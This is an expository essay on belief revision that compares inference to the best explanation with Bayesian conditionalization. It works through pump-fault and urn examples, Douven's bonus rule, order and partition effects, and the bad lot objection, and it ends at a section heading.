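# Belief revision by inference to the best explanation in artificial agents

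## Credences, conditionalization and inference to the best explanation

Belief revision is how an agent changes its beliefs in response to new information. The standard method in probability theory reweights every hypothesis according to how strongly it predicted the evidence. A more familiar method is inference to the best explanation, in which the agent asks which hypothesis would, if true, best explain the evidence, and then believes that hypothesis or at least becomes more confident in it. Doctors, detectives and mechanics reason this way, and engineers have built programs that do something similar. The two methods often agree, but philosophers have argued for decades about whether an agent makes a mistake by using inference to the best explanation when they don't.

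Suppose a program monitors a water pump whose motor is running hot and whose flow has dropped. The program considers two possible causes, a clogged filter and a worn bearing, and in this example exactly one of them is present. Clogged filters are more common than worn bearings, but they seldom produce this combination of symptoms, while worn bearings produce it more often than not.

If the program reweights both causes, it assigns about 63% to the bearing and 37% to the filter. Checking the filter takes five minutes and replacing the bearing takes a day, so it sends someone to check the filter first. If the program instead adopts the better explanation, it records the bearing as the cause, orders the part and stops investigating. The bearing may well be the cause, but the program no longer has a record of the 37% chance that it was the filter, so it has no reason to check the filter first.

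The percentages are credences. A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, expressed as a number from 0 to 1. Suppose that the program, knowing only that one of the two faults is present, starts with a credence of 0.7 in the clog and 0.3 in the bearing. These are its priors, the credences it holds before it takes the symptoms into account. It also needs likelihoods: the probability of the evidence if a given hypothesis is true. Say that a clog produces these symptoms 15% of the time and a worn bearing 60% of the time. (Likelihoods need not add up to 1, since each belongs to a different supposition.) The program multiplies each prior by its likelihood, then divides by the total so that the results sum to 1:

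- worn bearing: 0.60 × 0.3 = 0.180, and 0.180 / 0.285 ≈ 0.63
- clogged filter: 0.15 × 0.7 = 0.105, and 0.105 / 0.285 ≈ 0.37

The results are the posteriors, the credences after the evidence. The rule that produced them is conditionalization, or Bayes' rule: the new credence in H is the old credence in H given the evidence E. In symbols,

p(H | E) = p(E | H) × p(H) / p(E),

where p(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over all the hypotheses, here 0.285.

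Now a vibration reading comes back normal. Suppose that this happens 90% of the time with a clog and 30% of the time with a worn bearing, whatever the other symptoms. The same calculation raises the probability of a clog to about 0.64, so it is now more probable than the worn bearing. The program that reweights reaches this result without any extra mechanism, because it never dropped the clog. The program that adopted the bearing hypothesis can also switch to the clog, but only if it kept the earlier evidence and the rival hypothesis, and something triggers it to re-evaluate which cause best explains all the evidence.

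Conditionalization determines how credences change, given priors and likelihoods, but it does not supply the priors or likelihoods themselves. An agent can therefore start from odd priors and still conditionalize perfectly. Much of the dispute about explanation concerns where the priors and likelihoods should come from.

### From Peirce to Lipton

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the word "abduction" for reasoning from a surprising fact to a hypothesis that would explain it. If a surprising fact C would be "a matter of course" if A were true, there is reason to suspect, but only to suspect, that A is true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction*, he used abduction for forming hypotheses and left testing them to deduction and induction. His writings on abduction contain no notion of a *best* explanation.

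Peirce wanted abduction to be the source of new ideas, but Harry Frankfurt pointed out in 1958 that the hypothesis A already appears in the second premise, so someone must have thought of it before the inference begins. Coming up with hypotheses and choosing among them are separate tasks. The pump program only chooses, because an engineer wrote its list of causes.

Gilbert Harman gave the modern idea its name in a 1965 article. In a passage reproduced in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he said that "the inference to the best explanation" corresponds roughly to what others had called abduction, the method of hypothesis or eliminative induction. He preferred his own label because he thought the old ones misleading. His main thesis was that inductive generalization is a special case of inference to the best explanation. Harman held that an inference from "all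 observed A's are B's" to "all A's are B's" is warranted only where the generalization is the best explanation of the observations.

Harman also argued that, because several hypotheses might explain the same evidence, a reasoner must be able to reject the alternatives before concluding that one is true. He gave only a short list of criteria for comparing hypotheses: which is simpler, which is more plausible, which explains more and which is less ad hoc. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation*, a chapter on how scientists interpret experiments, points out that he did not define these criteria or say how to weigh them. The chapter also warns against assuming that real reasoners consider all the rival hypotheses. A beachcomber who sees footprints and infers that someone walked there has not ruled out the radioactive decay of foot-shaped patches of sand if she has never heard of radioactive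 decay. Which rivals a reasoner has eliminated is a question of fact, for programs as well as people. Our program has not ruled out a faulty power supply, because its list of hypotheses does not include one.

Peter Lipton did the most to clarify what "best" might mean. The best explanation could be the likeliest, the one most probably true, or the loveliest, the one that would provide the most understanding if it were true. These can be different explanations. Lipton (2000), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, gives the example of explaining why opium puts people to sleep by its "dormative power", which is almost certainly correct but explains almost nothing.

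Lipton argued that the inference has to be to the loveliest explanation. The advice to infer the likeliest hypothesis is empty, because what one wants from an account of inference is how people arrive at judgments of likeliness in the first place. (He compared it to the remark that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals.) His substantive claim was that scientists use loveliness as their guide to likeliness, and he listed three things a defender would have to do:

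- identify the features that make an explanation lovely, with scope, precision, mechanism, unification and simplicity as the candidates;
- show that lovely explanations are in general the ones people judge likely;
- show that people judge them likely *because* they are lovely.

He had a good historical case for the match between lovely and likely explanations. Ignaz Semmelweis, investigating childbed fever in a nineteenth-century hospital, noticed that nearly all the cases were in one of its two maternity wards. This contrast ruled out any cause common to both wards and pointed to the medical students, who came straight from autopsies and examined women only in the first ward. The fever there receded once they disinfected their hands. The explanation that accounted for the contrast was also the one the evidence supported.

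The "because" is much harder to establish, as Lipton saw. A critic can grant the match and say that only probability guides the inference. For instance, a precise prediction lends more support when it comes true because it was less probable beforehand, and this reasoning doesn't involve explanation. Lipton replied that the match itself needs explaining, and that his model explains it best. That reply uses the inference under dispute, so it is unlikely to persuade anyone who doubts the inference. It also doesn't rule out the critic's alternative, that people may find explanations lovely when they have the features that make them probable.

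### Three versions of the inference

Defenders of inference to the best explanation have had at least three different rules in mind, and an objection to one may not apply to the others.

In its textbook form, inference to the best explanation is a rule for outright belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) states it as inferring the truth of whichever candidate best explains the evidence. The result is a plain sentence, such as "the bearing is worn", which is convenient for anyone who has to act on it. The rule's weakness is that it draws an absolute conclusion from a comparison, since the best candidate on the list may still be a poor explanation. Lipton therefore added the condition that the best one be "sufficiently good". Finnur Dellsén proposed that when the best explanation barely beats the second best, one should believe only what both imply, which in the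 pump's case might be that the motor needs attention.

How this rule relates to credences depends on what belief is. The Lockean thesis holds that an agent is justified in believing a proposition exactly when its rational credence in it reaches some threshold. Explanation could then affect justified belief only by affecting credence. *Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* rejects this thesis and builds on an example of Lara Buchak's. Your phone is missing, and either Jake or Barbara took it. If all you know is that men are ten times likelier than women to steal phones, your credence in Jake's guilt should be about 0.91 (ten chances in eleven), yet it seems wrong to believe that he did it. If instead of the statistic you had pictures that incriminate Jake, which gives him a motive, and this evidence also brought your credence to 0.91, belief would seem justified. The paper proposes that the motive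 adds understanding, which can justify a belief without raising the credence. If this is right, an agent could form beliefs by inference to the best explanation while updating its credences strictly by conditionalization. The proposal relies on an intuition about Jake that a defender of the Lockean thesis may not share.

An older formal literature, usually called "belief revision" in logic and computer science, studies how to revise outright beliefs. It represents an agent's beliefs as a set of accepted sentences and asks which old ones to give up when a new sentence contradicts the set, so that the set changes as little as possible. Each sentence is either in the set or not, whereas a credence can move from 0.7 to 0.37 without the agent accepting or abandoning anything.

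**A rule for ranking credences.** A weaker norm requires only that the agent be more confident in better explanations than in worse ones. An agent can often satisfy it just by conditionalizing, if it gives the better explanation a higher prior or gives the evidence a higher likelihood under that explanation, as the pump program did for the bearing. When both hypotheses entail the evidence, both likelihoods equal 1, so only the priors can make the agent more confident in one than in the other.

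Whether the ranking norm always agrees with conditionalization depends on what makes one explanation better than another. If the pump's priors are changed to 0.9 for the clog and 0.1 for the bearing, conditionalization now puts the clog ahead, at 0.69, even though the bearing still makes the symptoms four times as probable. If a high prior is part of what makes an explanation good, as Samir Okasha has argued, the two need not conflict. If an explanation's goodness depends only on how strongly it predicts the evidence, a program following the ranking norm would favour the bearing against the base rates, which looks like a plain error.

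Some philosophers reconcile the two methods by using explanation to supply what conditionalization leaves open. Some treat it as a rule of thumb for estimating priors and likelihoods that a limited reasoner cannot work out. Lipton recommended that anyone who conditionalizes should let explanatory considerations settle the priors and, where necessary, the likelihoods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty by imagining a neighbour who cares nothing for explanation but happens to give the best explanations even higher priors than you do. On the mainstream Bayesian view, any coherent set of priors is as good as any other, so it is unclear whether following Lipton's advice would mean lowering his priors, raising them or keeping them as they are. Jonathan Weisberg starts from objective Bayesianism, the view that rational priors must obey principles beyond the probability axioms,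 and uses explanation as a source of such principles. Explanatory considerations would favour some ways of dividing up the possibilities over others, and the agent would spread its credence evenly within the favoured divisions. Weisberg admits that the proposal is still limited.

William Roche and Elliott Sober argue that the explanatory quality of a hypothesis is not evidence for it. Suppose that data on heavy smokers put the probability that Smith, a heavy smoker, has lung cancer at 0.6. Learning that smoking *causes* cancer leaves the probability at 0.6. The example is convincing where good frequency data already exist, but less so where an agent has no frequencies to go on, which is where inference to the best explanation was supposed to help as a rule of thumb.

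The boldest version of inference to the best explanation has the agent conditionalize and then raise its credence in the best explanation by a definite amount. After reaching 0.63 for the bearing, the agent adds a bonus because the bearing is the best explanation, which might bring it to 0.75. Bas van Fraassen sketched such a rule in 1989 to criticize it, and Igor Douven later made it precise and defended it. Any nonzero bonus makes the posteriors differ from those that conditionalization yields from the same priors and likelihoods. This exposes the agent to a betting argument that does not apply to an agent whose explanatory preferences are built into its priors.

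So favouring good explanations does not by itself violate probability theory. Whether it departs from conditionalization and whether anyone could exploit that departure are two further questions.

### Where an artificial agent's credences are

Settling either question for a particular machine requires finding its credences. This is easy for systems that store an explicit probability distribution. The pump program stores a table of hypotheses and their probabilities, and a planner may maintain a belief state, which is a probability distribution over the possible states of its environment. A tester can read off the priors and likelihoods, compute what conditionalization requires, and compare the result with what the program did, to the program's numerical precision.

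A neural network that has learned to act on partial information is harder to test. Its activations may carry information about hidden causes, but none is labelled as the probability that a bearing is worn. Researchers can train a second, smaller model, called a probe, to estimate such a probability from the activations. This tests the network and the probe together, so if the estimate differs from the correct posterior, the error may come from the probe. Even an accurate probe may be picking up information that the network does not use when it acts. One way to check whether the network uses the information is to alter the activations and see whether its behaviour changes.

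Outsiders can study many language models only through their outputs. They can elicit a credence by asking the model for a probability or, if the provider exposes them, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to different continuations, such as "bearing" and "filter". The two methods need not agree, and the results of either can change with the wording of the question. If separately elicited credences in exclusive and exhaustive hypotheses don't add up to 1, conditionalization has no coherent prior to start from, and a tester has to deal with that before assessing the update.

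Unless a tester has established a model's prior independently, they cannot tell from its final credence whether it broke the rule of conditionalization or followed it from a different starting point. Suppose that a model accepts the pump's likelihoods and, after seeing the symptoms, reports 0.75 for the bearing. If its prior was 0.3, the correct answer was 0.63, and the excess could reflect a bonus for the better explanation. If its prior was 0.43, conditionalization would also give 0.75.

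## The rule that gives the best explanation a bonus

A bonus of 0.135 raises the pump program's probability for the worn bearing from 0.63 to 0.75. The program multiplies each prior by its likelihood as before and gets 0.180 for the bearing and 0.105 for the clog. Because the bearing explains the symptoms better, the program adds 0.135 to the bearing's figure. It then divides both figures by the new total, 0.420, to get probabilities of 0.75 for the bearing and 0.25 for the clog.

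Pettigrew (2021), in *On the pragmatic and epistemic virtues of inference to the best explanation*, argues against the rule that van Fraassen sketched and Douven defends, but states it in its most general form. Take a set of hypotheses H1, …, Hn, exactly one of which is true, and evidence E with a prior probability above zero. The new credence in Hi is proportional to

p(Hi) × p(E | Hi) + f(Hi, E),

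and the agent divides by the sum of these terms over all the hypotheses. The function f is a reward that depends on how well Hi explains E. In Douven's version the reward is a fixed amount c for the best explanation and nothing for the rest, and if k hypotheses tie for best, each gets c/k. This is the explanationist rule. Setting c to 0 turns it back into conditionalization.

The formula doesn't specify which explanation counts as best. For coin tossing, *The Ecological Rationality of Explanatory Reasoning* (Douven 2020) uses van Fraassen's suggestion that the best hypothesis about a coin's bias is the one closest to the observed frequency of heads. If the candidate biases are spaced 0.1 apart and 32 of the first 99 tosses land heads, the hypothesis that the bias is 0.3 gets the bonus.

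A little algebra shows what the bonus does. Prior times likelihood equals p(E) times the credence that conditionalization would give, so the rule is a weighted average:

new credence = (1 − w) × conditionalized credence + w × share of the bonus, where w = c / (c + p(E)).

An explanation's share is 1 if it alone is best, 1/k if it is one of k tied for best, and 0 otherwise. For the pump, w is 0.135/0.420, or about 0.32, so the program moves roughly a third of the way from the Bayesian answer to certainty that the bearing is worn. The same c moves an agent further when the evidence was less probable, which causes most of the rule's odd behaviour.

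The result also depends on when the agent adds the bonus. *The Art of Abduction*, a review of Douven's 2022 book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, describes a different rule, in which the agent conditionalizes first, then adds the bonus, then lowers its credence in the other hypotheses until everything sums to 1. Under this rule, a bonus of only 0.12 brings the bearing to 0.75, the bonus's effect doesn't depend on p(E), and a large enough bonus would push a credence above 1. An engineer who copies a value of c from a published simulation needs to know at which step the simulation added it.

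### One draw from an urn

Pettigrew's main example is an urn with three balls. Either two are violet and one is green (H1), or two are green and one is violet (H2). The agent gives the two hypotheses equal priors and draws a ball at random.

The likelihoods come from the Principal Principle, the norm that credence in an outcome should equal its known objective chance. The chance of violet is 2/3 under H1 and 1/3 under H2, so these are also the likelihoods. Suppose the ball is violet. Multiplying prior by likelihood gives 1/3 for H1 and 1/6 for H2, so conditionalization gives H1 a credence of 2/3.

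H1 is also the better explanation of a violet ball, so the explanationist rule adds c to its term:

(1/3 + c) / (1/2 + c) = (2 + 6c) / (3 + 6c).

At c = 0.5 this is 5/6, halfway between 2/3 and certainty. At c = 0.05, the value Douven used in his early simulations, it is about 0.70.

The reason for wanting more than 2/3, as Pettigrew reports it, is that conditionalization favours the better explanation but not by enough. It is hard to see what "enough" could mean in this example. If a fair coin decides which urn the agent gets, two thirds of the violet balls drawn will come from the urn with two violet balls, so an agent that assigns that urn a probability of 5/6 will be overconfident. H1 is the better explanation here only because it makes violet more probable, and conditionalization already accounts for that through the likelihood. A bonus would be easier to defend if it rewarded something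 the likelihood leaves out, such as a mechanism, but the urn example would not show the benefits of that kind of bonus.

### Bonuses in proportion to explanatory power

Douven's rule gives a fixed bonus to the best explanation and none to the runner-up, however close it came. Two variants spread the bonus across more than one hypothesis. They come from experiments that Douven ran with Jonah Schupbach, in which participants saw two urns of 40 balls, one with 30 black balls and the other with 15. The experimenter tossed a fair coin to choose an urn and drew ten balls from it without letting the participants see which urn it was. After each draw, the participants rated how well each hypothesis explained the draws so far and estimated the probability that the chosen urn was the one with 30 black balls.

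The correct probabilities alone predicted these answers much less well than the correct probabilities together with the participants' own ratings of the explanations. In a later analysis Douven and Schupbach replaced the ratings with formulas for explanatory power, and the predictions still beat those from the correct probabilities alone. Two formulas did particularly well. One, due to Karl Popper, is

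[p(E | H) − p(E)] / [p(E | H) + p(E)],

and the other, due to I. J. Good, is ln[p(E | H) / p(E)]. Both are positive when H makes the evidence more probable than it was on average and negative when H makes it less probable.

Douven turns each formula into an update rule. If M is the chosen measure, the new credence in H is proportional to

p(H) × p(E | H) × [1 + c × M(H, E)].

A good explanation gains a percentage of its own weight, and a poor one loses a percentage. With a violet ball and c = 0.5, Popper's measure is 1/7 for H1 and −1/5 for H2, and the rule gives H1 a probability of about 0.70. Good's rule gives about 0.74. Both raise H1's probability less than the fixed bonus, which gave 0.83 at the same c.

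The multiplication matters most for improbable hypotheses. Suppose the pump program adds sabotage to its list, with a prior of one in a thousand, and a saboteur would be certain to produce these symptoms. Conditionalization gives sabotage a probability of less than half a percent. If the best explanation is the one that makes the evidence most probable, sabotage now receives the fixed bonus of 0.135, which raises its probability to about 32%. Under Popper's or Good's rule it stays below half a percent, because the bonus is a percentage of a very small number. The size of the fixed bonus doesn't depend on the prior, so an agent that uses it should take the prior into account when deciding which explanation is best.

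Good's rule can give a negative credence to a hypothesis that explains the evidence badly enough, because its logarithm has no lower limit. At c = 0.25, this happens once the hypothesis's likelihood falls below about 2% of p(E). A program using the rule would have to set a minimum. Popper's measure never goes below −1, so it avoids this problem for c up to 1.

### The same draws in a different order

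Agents seldom get all their evidence at once. Suppose our agent draws a violet ball, puts it back, and then draws a green one. If the agent conditionalizes, the two draws cancel and its credence in H1 returns to 1/2. The agent gets the same result whether it updates its current credences on the new draw or updates its original priors on both draws together.

For the explanationist rule it does make a difference, and the formula allows at least three procedures. Here they are at c = 0.5.

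- The agent goes back to the original priors and updates on both draws at once. Each hypothesis gives the sequence a likelihood of 2/9, so they explain it equally well and split the bonus. H1 ends at 1/2.
- The agent updates its current credences on the newest draw and gives the bonus to whichever hypothesis best explains that draw. It starts from 5/6 for H1. The green ball brings the terms to 5/18 and 2/18, and H2, which explains green better, gains 9/18. H1 ends at 5/16.
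- The agent updates its current credences on the newest draw, but the bonus goes to the best explanation of all the draws so far. That is a tie, so each hypothesis gains 1/4. H1 ends at 19/32.

Reversing the order of the draws gives the right-hand column below.

| Procedure (c = 0.5) | H1 after violet, green | H1 after green, violet |
|---|---|---|
| Conditionalization | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Original priors, bonus for all draws | 1/2 | 1/2 |
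| Current credences, bonus for newest draw | 5/16 | 11/16 |
| Current credences, bonus for all draws | 19/32 | 13/32 |

Pettigrew distinguishes rewarding the best explanation of the newest draw from rewarding the best explanation of the total evidence, and says that Douven's rules do the latter. This settles which hypothesis gets the bonus, but not whether the bonus is added to the agent's original priors or to its latest credences. Pettigrew defines an update rule as a function of a prior and the total evidence, which suggests going back to the original priors. Douven's formula, which matches the last row of the table, instead starts from the agent's latest credences and gives the bonus to the best explanation of all the tosses so far.

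Rewarding only the newest draw is the least attractive of the three, because one draw can outweigh any number of earlier ones. Suppose the agent has seen so many violet balls that its credence in H1 is practically 1. If it then sees a single green ball, its credence in H1 falls to 0.4 at c = 0.5, even though a green ball is only twice as probable under H2 as under H1.

Douven's procedure is steadier but favours whichever hypothesis led early on. With ten draws, six of them violet, and c = 0.05, the probability of H1 ends at about 0.93 if the violet balls all come first and about 0.73 if the green balls do. Conditionalization gives 0.8 in both cases. In a real system the order may depend on which sensor happened to report first, and two copies of a program with the same priors and the same data would then disagree only because the data arrived in a different order.

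An agent that always returns to its original priors avoids this problem, but it must store those priors and a record of everything it has seen. It also has a worse problem.

### A fixed bonus and a long record

An exact sequence of draws becomes less probable as it gets longer, but the bonus stays the same size, so it makes up a growing share of the total.

The agent can also update its original priors on the same ten draws all at once, six violet and four green in a particular order. The likelihoods are 64/59,049 under H1 and 16/59,049 under H2. Conditionalization depends only on their ratio, 4 to 1, and gives H1 a probability of 0.8. But p(E) is now about 0.0007, and the bonus of 0.05 is more than seventy times as large. The explanationist rule therefore gives H1 about 0.997, which in effect returns the agent to the textbook rule of simply believing the best explanation.

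The rule behaves more strangely when the hypotheses are nearly tied. After five violet and five green balls, they are tied and H1 has a probability of 0.5. One more violet ball raises it to 0.998, and a green ball after that returns it to 0.5. Under conditionalization, the same two balls move the probability from 0.5 to 0.67 and back.

The result also depends on how finely the agent describes its evidence. If it records only that six of the ten balls were violet, without their order, the evidence is 210 times as probable, because there are 210 such orders. The bonus then counts for much less, and H1 gets 0.85 instead of 0.997, even though the order carries no information about the urn. Conditionalization gives 0.8 either way, because the factor of 210 multiplies both likelihoods and cancels. It also cancels in Popper's and Good's rules, which at c = 0.05 both give about 0.81 for either description.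 The problem therefore comes from adding a constant to a quantity that shrinks. A defender of the fixed bonus could add it after normalizing, as in the review's version, or use Douven's procedure, where each bonus is weighed against the probability of a single draw. The second option makes the result depend on the order of the draws again.

The result also depends on how finely the agent divides up its hypotheses. In the pump example, suppose the agent splits clogs into two kinds. Clogs of sand have a prior of 0.07 and produce the symptoms 90% of the time. All other clogs have a prior of 0.63 and produce them about 7% of the time. Together, the two kinds have the same prior and predict the symptoms as well as the single clog hypothesis did. But sand is now the hypothesis that makes the symptoms most probable, so the bonus of 0.135 moves from the bearing to sand. Although the agent has learned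 nothing new about the pump, the clogs' combined probability rises from 0.25 to 0.57 and the bearing's falls from 0.75 to 0.43.

*Explanatory Inference Un-Locke-d* describes a related objection by Nevin Climenhaga to inferring the best explanation outright. The hypothesis that best explains the evidence at one level of description may contradict the one that best explains it at another. A builder who wants a fixed bonus therefore has to choose a level beforehand and keep to it. I know of no agreed way to make that choice, and it can decide which part the program orders.

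### Favouring explanations without a bonus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a dilemma posed by van Fraassen. A probabilistic rule for favouring explanations is redundant if it agrees with conditionalization, and if it departs from conditionalization, it exposes the agent to bets that together lose money whatever happens. Several philosophers accept that an agent should conditionalize but deny that this makes explanation redundant. They disagree about where explanation enters an agent's reasoning, so an engineer would build a different program depending on which of them she followed.

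An agent that conditionalizes can favour the better explanation only through its priors or its likelihoods. Pettigrew points out that the priors can't do this in the urn example, because a violet ball should favour H1 and a green ball H2, and no single ordering of the priors does both. The likelihoods can, but the Principal Principle has already fixed them, which leaves no room for a bonus. To reach 5/6 by conditionalizing from equal priors, the agent would have to treat the chance of violet under H1 as 5/6, even though two of the three balls are violet under H1.

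When the chances are unknown, as they are in most problems, Weisberg and Michael Huemer want explanation to constrain the priors. Both start from the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives rival possibilities equal priors unless it has a reason not to. The resulting priors depend on how the agent divides up the possibilities. Suppose it is going to draw two balls, replacing the first. If it spreads its credence evenly over the four possible sequences of colours, seeing a violet ball leaves its credence in a second violet ball at 1/2. An agent that treated longer sequences this way would never learn anything from them. If it spreads its credence evenly over the two possible contents of the urn, a violet ball raises its credence in another to 5/9. In 2009, Huemer proposed applying indifference to whatever comes first in the order of explanation. The contents of the urn explain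 the draws, so the possible contents get equal priors.

Weisberg allows for several acceptable divisions. The agent would work out the priors for each and then take a weighted average, using explanatory considerations to set the weights. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that nobody has said how these considerations should set the weights, and that an agent with a short list of divisions may only have overlooked the others. Frank Cabrera also objects that some of the features people value in explanations have no bearing on whether a hypothesis is true. If he is right, a program that raised a hypothesis's prior for every feature people value would be biased.

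On this view, an engineer would have the program use explanatory considerations only to set its priors. The program scores its hypotheses on qualities it can judge without the new evidence, such as simplicity, stores the resulting priors, and from then on only conditionalizes. An inspector can recompute every later credence. If the program instead sets its "priors" after looking at how well each hypothesis explains the symptoms, and then conditionalizes on those same symptoms, it mistakenly counts them twice.

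Leah Henderson argued in 2014 that an explicit bonus is unnecessary, because a Bayesian who assigns priors and likelihoods on ordinary grounds will often find the better explanation more probable anyway. Her main example is the backward loops that planets appear to make in the sky. The core of Copernicus's theory accounts for them, whereas Ptolemy's theory depends more on auxiliary assumptions, and she suggests that the likelihoods reflect this difference.

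In the pump example, suppose another hypothesis is a faulty sensor, which could produce any of twenty patterns of readings with equal probability. One setting of the fault fits the observed symptoms perfectly, but the hypothesis as a whole gives them a likelihood of only 1/20, against 0.6 for the bearing. Conditionalization therefore penalizes the sensor hypothesis for being compatible with so many patterns, without a separate rule against ad hoc explanations. A builder who takes this view can leave out the explanation module, but the program must average each hypothesis's likelihood over all its settings. If it instead scores only the setting that fits best, the faulty sensor gets a likelihood of 1 and the penalty disappears.

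Okasha, Timothy McGrew, Lipton and Dellsén have all defended some form of the heuristic view, on which explanation helps an agent estimate probabilities that it can't calculate. In *Abductive Reasoning in Science*, Dellsén (2024) treats reasoning from explanations as a collection of strategies for approximating probabilistic reasoning, with standards that vary with the purpose. The standard is low for deciding which hypothesis to investigate next, but becoming highly confident that a hypothesis is true takes a good deal of evidence gathered over time, and the attempt may fail. For the pump, "the bearing explains this best" might justify inspecting the bearing long before it justified a replacement.

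The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sketches a possible reply for Bayesians, especially the more modest ones. An agent should refrain from Bayesian reasoning altogether if it can't determine its priors and likelihoods and can't expect further evidence to make them unimportant. That advice is more useful to a scientist who can suspend judgment than to a program that has to decide today whether to shut the pump down.

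In *The Supremacy of IBE over Bayesian Conditionalization* (IBE stands for inference to the best explanation), Park (2023) reverses the heuristic view. He argues that we can adjust the probability of a hypothesis in light of evidence only because the hypothesis best explains that evidence, so conditionalization depends on the inference it was supposed to replace. This seems too strong as a claim about updating. In the urn example, the agent also adjusts its credence in H2, the worse explanation of a violet ball, and it needs only a likelihood for either adjustment. Park's distinction between people who develop explanations and people who adjust the probabilities of existing ones is more convincing, because conditionalization only adjusts probabilities.

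If explanation is a heuristic, any gap between the program's credence and the conditionalized one is an error, tolerable only while the exact calculation takes too much computation. If the explanationist rule is right, the gap is intended. It can be hard to tell which way people are using explanation. In *The Art of Abduction*, another review of Douven's book, Davey asks whether participants in the urn experiments used explanation as a stand-in for Bayesian calculations they found too difficult, and complains that Douven never confronts the question directly. A program can do these calculations easily. Given the contents of both urns and equal priors, a program that uses explanation only as a heuristic should calculate the answer and report 2/3 after a violet ball, while one that follows the explanationist rule will still report more than 2/3.

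## Finding candidate explanations and scoring them

If the pump's real fault is a failing power supply, its program will get the answer wrong, because the only causes on its list are the clog and the bearing. In 1989 van Fraassen based an objection to inference to the best explanation on this problem. The inference picks the best of the hypotheses that somebody has proposed, and these may be a "bad lot", in which every hypothesis is false. An agent that believes the winner must already think the truth is more likely to be on the list than off it, and comparing the candidates gives it no reason to think so.

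Dellsén, in *Reactionary Responses to the Bad Lot Objection*, adapts an example from van Fraassen. You hear scratching in the wall and the patter of little feet, and your cheese disappears. Suppose you don't think of a mouse and consider only three explanations: someone is playing an elaborate prank, you are hallucinating and losing your memory at the same time, or the cheese has come to life. The prank is the best of the three, but it is still very improbable.

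Ladyman, Douven and colleagues (1997) point out in *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* that the problem would remain even if the best explanation of any evidence were generally true. A reasoner would still need the further premise that no explanation she has failed to think of is as good as the best one she has. The objection would therefore stand even if Lipton had shown that lovely explanations tend to be likely.

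### Replies to the bad lot

Lipton had two replies. In the first, the agent compares a hypothesis with its own negation, since one of the two must be true. Dellsén objects that a negation usually explains nothing. If you come home to a broken lock and missing valuables, "somebody broke in" explains what you see, but "nobody broke in" doesn't. The break-in would win automatically, and so would any other hypothesis that explained the evidence, however absurd. Lipton's second reply was to make the comparison indirectly. If "somebody broke in at noon" ranks above "nobody broke in", then "somebody broke in" must rank above it too. But an agent that can't compare the break-in with its negation can't compare a break-in at noon with that negation either.

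Lipton's second reply starts from van Fraassen's concession that scientists reliably rank the theories they have. Lipton argued that they could do this only if their background theories were roughly true. Those theories came from earlier rounds of proposing and ranking, so scientists must also be good at proposing true theories. Dellsén finds "reliable" ambiguous. Scientists can correctly rank theories by how well the available evidence supports them even if their background theories are false, because evidence can mislead. Ranking theories by their closeness to the truth does require true background theories, but nobody can do that reliably when the evidence misleads. Until the 1950s or 1960s, the evidence arguably favoured fixed continents over Wegener's continental drift, and geologists who ranked the theories accordingly did nothing wrong.

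Jonah Schupbach replied in 2014 that every form of inference gives bad results when its inputs are bad. Nobody blames modus ponens (the step from "if A then B" and "A" to "B") for a false premise. Dellsén answers that the premises of an inference to the best explanation are the evidence and the claim that one candidate explains it best, not the hypotheses on the list. In the cheese example, both premises are true. Inference to the best explanation can therefore lead from true premises to an improbable conclusion, which modus ponens can't do, and this seems to me to settle the matter against Schupbach.

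Other philosophers change the rule. Alan Musgrave, like Lipton, required the best explanation to also be good enough, but Dellsén complains that nobody has worked out what "good enough" means. Iranzo (2001), in *Bad Lots, Good Explanations*, denies that justification for believing an explanation depends on comparing it with rivals. Davey (2024), in *There Are No Bad Lots, Only Bad Formulations*, lets an agent draw the inference only once it has certain justified beliefs about the set of all easily available explanations, so the inference comes late in inquiry. Dellsén would have the agent use the best explanation it has only to guide further investigation, for which there is no better starting point.

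The pump program can follow Dellsén's advice without changes. Davey's condition is harder to meet, because the program has no beliefs about which explanations its engineer left out.

### Leaving room for an unknown cause

Park claims that the bad lot objection also applies to conditionalization, and the pump program shows why. It gives the bearing a probability of 63% by assuming that exactly one of its two listed causes is present, which amounts to a prior of 1 that the truth is on its list. No later reading can raise the probability of a faulty power supply, because the program has no such hypothesis, so if that is the real cause, the program will stay wrong even if it conditionalizes perfectly.

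Conditionalization does give the engineer a way to represent the doubt. She can add a catch-all hypothesis, "something else", and give it a prior of, say, 0.05, which shrinks the other two priors to 0.665 and 0.285. She then needs the probability of the symptoms given "something else", which she has no good way to work out. If she guesses 0.1, the catch-all's posterior probability is about 2% and the bearing's is 62%. If she guesses 1, they are 16% and 53%. The bearing is about 1.7 times as probable as the clog in both cases, so the program's comparison of the named causes is much more reliable than the probability it gives to either.

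Suppose she guessed 0.1, and later a technician suggests the power supply. The program can't conditionalize on this, because the suggestion isn't new evidence about the pump and the program's old probabilities didn't include one for the power supply. The engineer has to revise the list by hand. She might move 0.04 of the catch-all's prior to the power supply and estimate that a faulty supply would produce the symptoms 90% of the time. Applying the old evidence to the new list gives the power supply a probability of about 12%, though the entire catch-all had only 2% before. Her guess of 0.1 was far too low, and she found this out only by naming one of the explanations it covered.

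In *Explanatory Reasoning & Informativeness*, McCain and Poston (2024) point out that standard Bayesianism idealizes agents by giving every logical truth a probability of 1, which implies that an agent already has a credence in every possible explanation. Real reasoners don't, so McCain and Poston recommend first adding the new hypothesis to one's credences and then checking whether the evidence raises its probability. This is sensible, but the first step is not conditionalization, and the rule doesn't specify how large a prior the new hypothesis should get.

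Adding a bonus for the best explanation makes the agent give less probability to unknown causes. The catch-all hypothesis, "something else", explains nothing in particular, so it never receives the bonus. With the catch-all's likelihood set at 1, a bonus of 0.135 for the bearing hypothesis lowers the probability of "something else" from 16% to 11%.

Some missing hypotheses are ordinary, such as a clogged filter together with a worn bearing. Henderson (2022), in *Inference to the Best Explanation, Bayesianism and the problem of logical constraints*, observes that a single-cause hypothesis often competes with one that combines several causes, although the two are compatible. *On the Logical Structure of Best Explanations* reinterprets inference to the best explanation so that an agent can infer several hypotheses together or stay agnostic between them. A program that conditionalizes can handle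 the same problem by listing "only the clog", "only the bearing" and "both" as separate hypotheses.

### Updating when every hypothesis is false

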